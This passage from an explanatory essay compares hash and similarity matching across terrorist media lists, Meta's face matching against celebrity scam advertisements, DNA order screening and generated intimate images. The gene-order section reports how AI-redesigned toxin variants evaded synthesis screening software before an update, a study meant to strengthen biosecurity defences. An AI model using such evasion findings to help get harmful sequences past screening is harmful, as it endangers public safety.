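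Nobody has published a good measure of how much evidence is lost to matching. In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked the social-media posts it had cited in its reports since 2007 and found that 11% had disappeared. Some users may have deleted their own posts, and platforms also remove material with classifiers, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of hash lists. It still shows that rights groups can't rely on platforms to preserve evidence. Platforms could reduce the loss by keeping sealed copies of what they remove for investigators to request later.

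Context also makes the list harder to maintain. As Ofcom noted in 2022, terrorism has no single, globally recognised definition. GIFCT at first accepted only images and videos from groups on the UN's sanctions list for al-Qaida and ISIL. In 2019 it added recordings that attackers make of their own violence, and after a 2021 review it added manifestos and branded propaganda. The wider criteria cover far-right attackers, whom the UN list left out, but require more judgement about each entry.

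Members can comment on one another's entries, and by the end of 2025 about 2% of hashes had such feedback. Most of it agreed with the entry, which is mildly reassuring about those hashes but not about the rest. Companies may also withdraw a hash when extremists start or stop using an image, which rarely happens with child abuse material. They sometimes withdraw hashes because privacy law has required them to delete the original file, and nobody can recheck an entry without it. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes work with START, an American research consortium on terrorism, that produced recommendations on transparency and accuracy for GIFCT to carry out during 2025.

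An error in a shared list can reach many services. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025 and names 23 companies and services that use its database or are connecting to it. X, which co-founded GIFCT as Twitter, left that year. Only members have access, so X, a large platform for news footage, no longer checks uploads against the list.

### Celebrities in scam advertisements

A typical scam advertisement of this kind shows a famous person, often in a generated video, recommending an investment or a miracle cure. Ofcom (2026) reports that 51% of online adults in the UK have seen a potentially fraudulent advertisement, and estimates that victims there lose more than £200 million a year.

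In its 2022 overview, Ofcom wrote that no shared hash list for fraudulent advertisements existed, though one was theoretically feasible. This still seems to be largely true. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026) proposes seven moderation measures for the largest social platforms and seven for the largest search engines, none of which is a shared list. Ofcom postponed its proposals on detection technology to a separate consultation, planned for autumn 2026. Companies do share other warning signs, such as scam web addresses, through the Global Signal Exchange, which Google helped set up in 2024.

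A list of images would miss much of this fraud, because a scammer can generate a new picture for each campaign. It could also block lawful advertisements. Some scammers use a genuine publicity photograph, and if a platform listed its hash, the star's real sponsors could not use the picture. The scammer can't change the face, however, because the scheme depends on people recognising it. Hashing compares whole files and can't pick out a person inside them, so Meta compares faces instead.

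Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024) describes how the company uses face matching against scam advertisements that feature public figures. Automated systems first examine an advertisement's text, image or video. If they flag it as a possible scam of this kind, they compare the face in it with the public figure's profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blocks the advertisement if the faces match and it determines that the advertisement is a scam. It then deletes the facial data from the advertisement, whether or not the faces match.

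YouTube's likeness detection, by contrast, scans the faces in every new video. Meta's narrower search avoids scanning the faces of most people in advertisements, but a scam that the first filter misses never reaches the comparison. Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* says the company may also apply the technology in limited circumstances to content about violent events or child sexual exploitation.

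The published results come from Meta itself. According to Social Media Today, the company said that user reports of celebrity scam advertisements had fallen by 22% since it introduced the system, and that face recognition had more than doubled the volume it could detect and remove in testing. The system then covered nearly 500,000 public figures, and Engadget's *Meta sues advertisers in Brazil and China over 'celeb bait' scams* later put the number at more than 500,000.

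A system can catch twice as many scams as before and still miss most of them. Suppose scammers keep placing the same number of advertisements and users report a constant share of those that get through. If Meta's detection rate rises from 18% to 36%, the share that gets through falls from 82% to 64%, and reports fall by 22%. This is only an illustration, because Meta's two figures come from different settings, but it is consistent with both. Reports could also have fallen because scammers switched to other tricks or because users stopped bothering to report.

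Platforms can get more context about an advertisement than about an ordinary post, because they have a contract with the advertiser, can ask for proof of identity and can check with the celebrity. Ofcom proposes that platforms verify that people who open advertising accounts work for the business they claim to represent, and that anyone advertising investments is legally allowed to do so. These checks would also catch scams that don't show a celebrity.

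Meta, however, is also paid for the advertisements it checks. Dataconomy's *Meta launches new AI tools to detect celebrity impersonators* (2026) reports that Meta removed 159 million scam advertisements of all kinds in 2025. It also reports Meta's estimate that marketing for scams and banned products could have brought in 10% of its 2024 revenue. Outside figures on what the system misses would therefore be more useful than more counts of removals.

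### Gene orders

Many companies that make custom DNA for laboratories compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences before filling it, because some genes carry the instructions for toxins or parts of viruses. As in perceptual hashing, the software looks for close matches to a listed sequence as well as exact copies.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), published in *Science*, tested whether the software that DNA companies use to screen orders still catches listed proteins after AI redesigns them. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and partner organisations had AI produce variants of 72 harmful proteins, about 76,000 in all according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, and ran the corresponding sequences through the software. It flagged nearly all the original proteins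 but missed many of the variants.

| What the software checked | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| AI-redesigned variants | One tool flagged about 23% | Tools flagged 72% on average |
| The most hazardous variants | No separate figure in the news reports | Tools flagged nearly all |

The figures come from *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025), which also reports that all the variants of one toxin escaped in some tests. Science News reports that the updated software missed about 3% of variants, which seems to conflict with the average of 72%. The 3% probably refers only to the designs that the researchers considered most dangerous. The first row compares one tool with an average of several, so its measure of the improvement is less precise than it looks. Most suppliers of the software issued an upgrade.

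The researchers worked entirely on computers and made no proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would still be harmful. Someone who alters an abuse image to evade a hash can see that it still shows the abuse, but a person who redesigns a protein can't tell from the sequence alone whether it still works, so getting past the screen is only part of the task.

Matching works well for the listed sequences because they come from known organisms and change slowly. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that screening looks for known proteins of concern, and that predicting dangerous new ones is a significant future challenge. Image matching has the same limit with newly generated pictures.

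Context matters here too, because a laboratory may need a dangerous gene to develop a vaccine. But a DNA company can ask who the customer is and hold the order until it gets an answer, whereas a platform can't question everyone who uploads a photograph.

Scientists can also test lists of sequences in a way that isn't possible for lists of glorifying videos. For *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a set of dangerous and harmless sequences and sent it to the developers of screening tools without saying which were which. Every tool found more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly. Most disagreements involved a single tool and came from differences in its method or in how its developers defined a sequence of concern. People dispute definitions here too, but in this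 test they affected only a few entries.

The United States has since given NIST responsibility for the official list, under a policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains that anyone who buys synthetic DNA with federal life-sciences money must use a certified supplier, which has to verify its customers and report flagged orders. NIST will also test the screening tools by attacking them. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but doesn't bind privately funded buyers, and NTI wants Congress to extend it to the whole market. No regulator yet requires comparable testing of the hash functions that platforms use.

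### Where generated intimate images fall

If the person in a generated intimate image hasn't consented, a copy is harmful almost wherever it appears, as with child abuse material. A journalist can report on a fake without reprinting it. Once the person has reported the image, their objection applies to every later copy.

StopNCII's list is weaker than the IWF's because nobody can recheck its entries, while the IWF's analysts can recheck theirs. The table needs separate rows for generated images that recur and those that don't.

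| Case | Does the same item recur? | Is a copy harmful wherever it appears? | Can somebody keep a trustworthy list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known child abuse images | Yes, often for years | Yes | Yes, analysts can check each picture |
| Terrorist material | Yes for attack videos, less often for newly generated propaganda | No, news reports and evidence use the same footage | Partly, because definitions differ and few entries have feedback |
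| Scam advertisements with generated celebrities | The face recurs, but the picture may not | Usually, if it appears as an advertisement | Yes for faces, but there seems to be no shared list of pictures |
| Gene orders | Yes for known sequences, only partly for redesigned ones | No, some laboratories have good reasons to order them | Yes, scientists can test the entries |
| Generated intimate image, already listed | Yes, when people repost it | Almost always | Partly, because the victim knows whether she consented but nobody else has checked |
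| Generated intimate image, newly made | No | Almost always | Not for this image, which nobody has reported yet |

The scam and gene cases suggest a remedy for the problem in the last row, which is to match something the abuser has to keep. Meta matches the celebrity's face, and gene screeners look for what remains of the original sequence. In an intimate fake, the part the abuser has to keep is usually the victim's face. Meta can take reference pictures of a celebrity from their public profile, but a private individual would have to enrol first.
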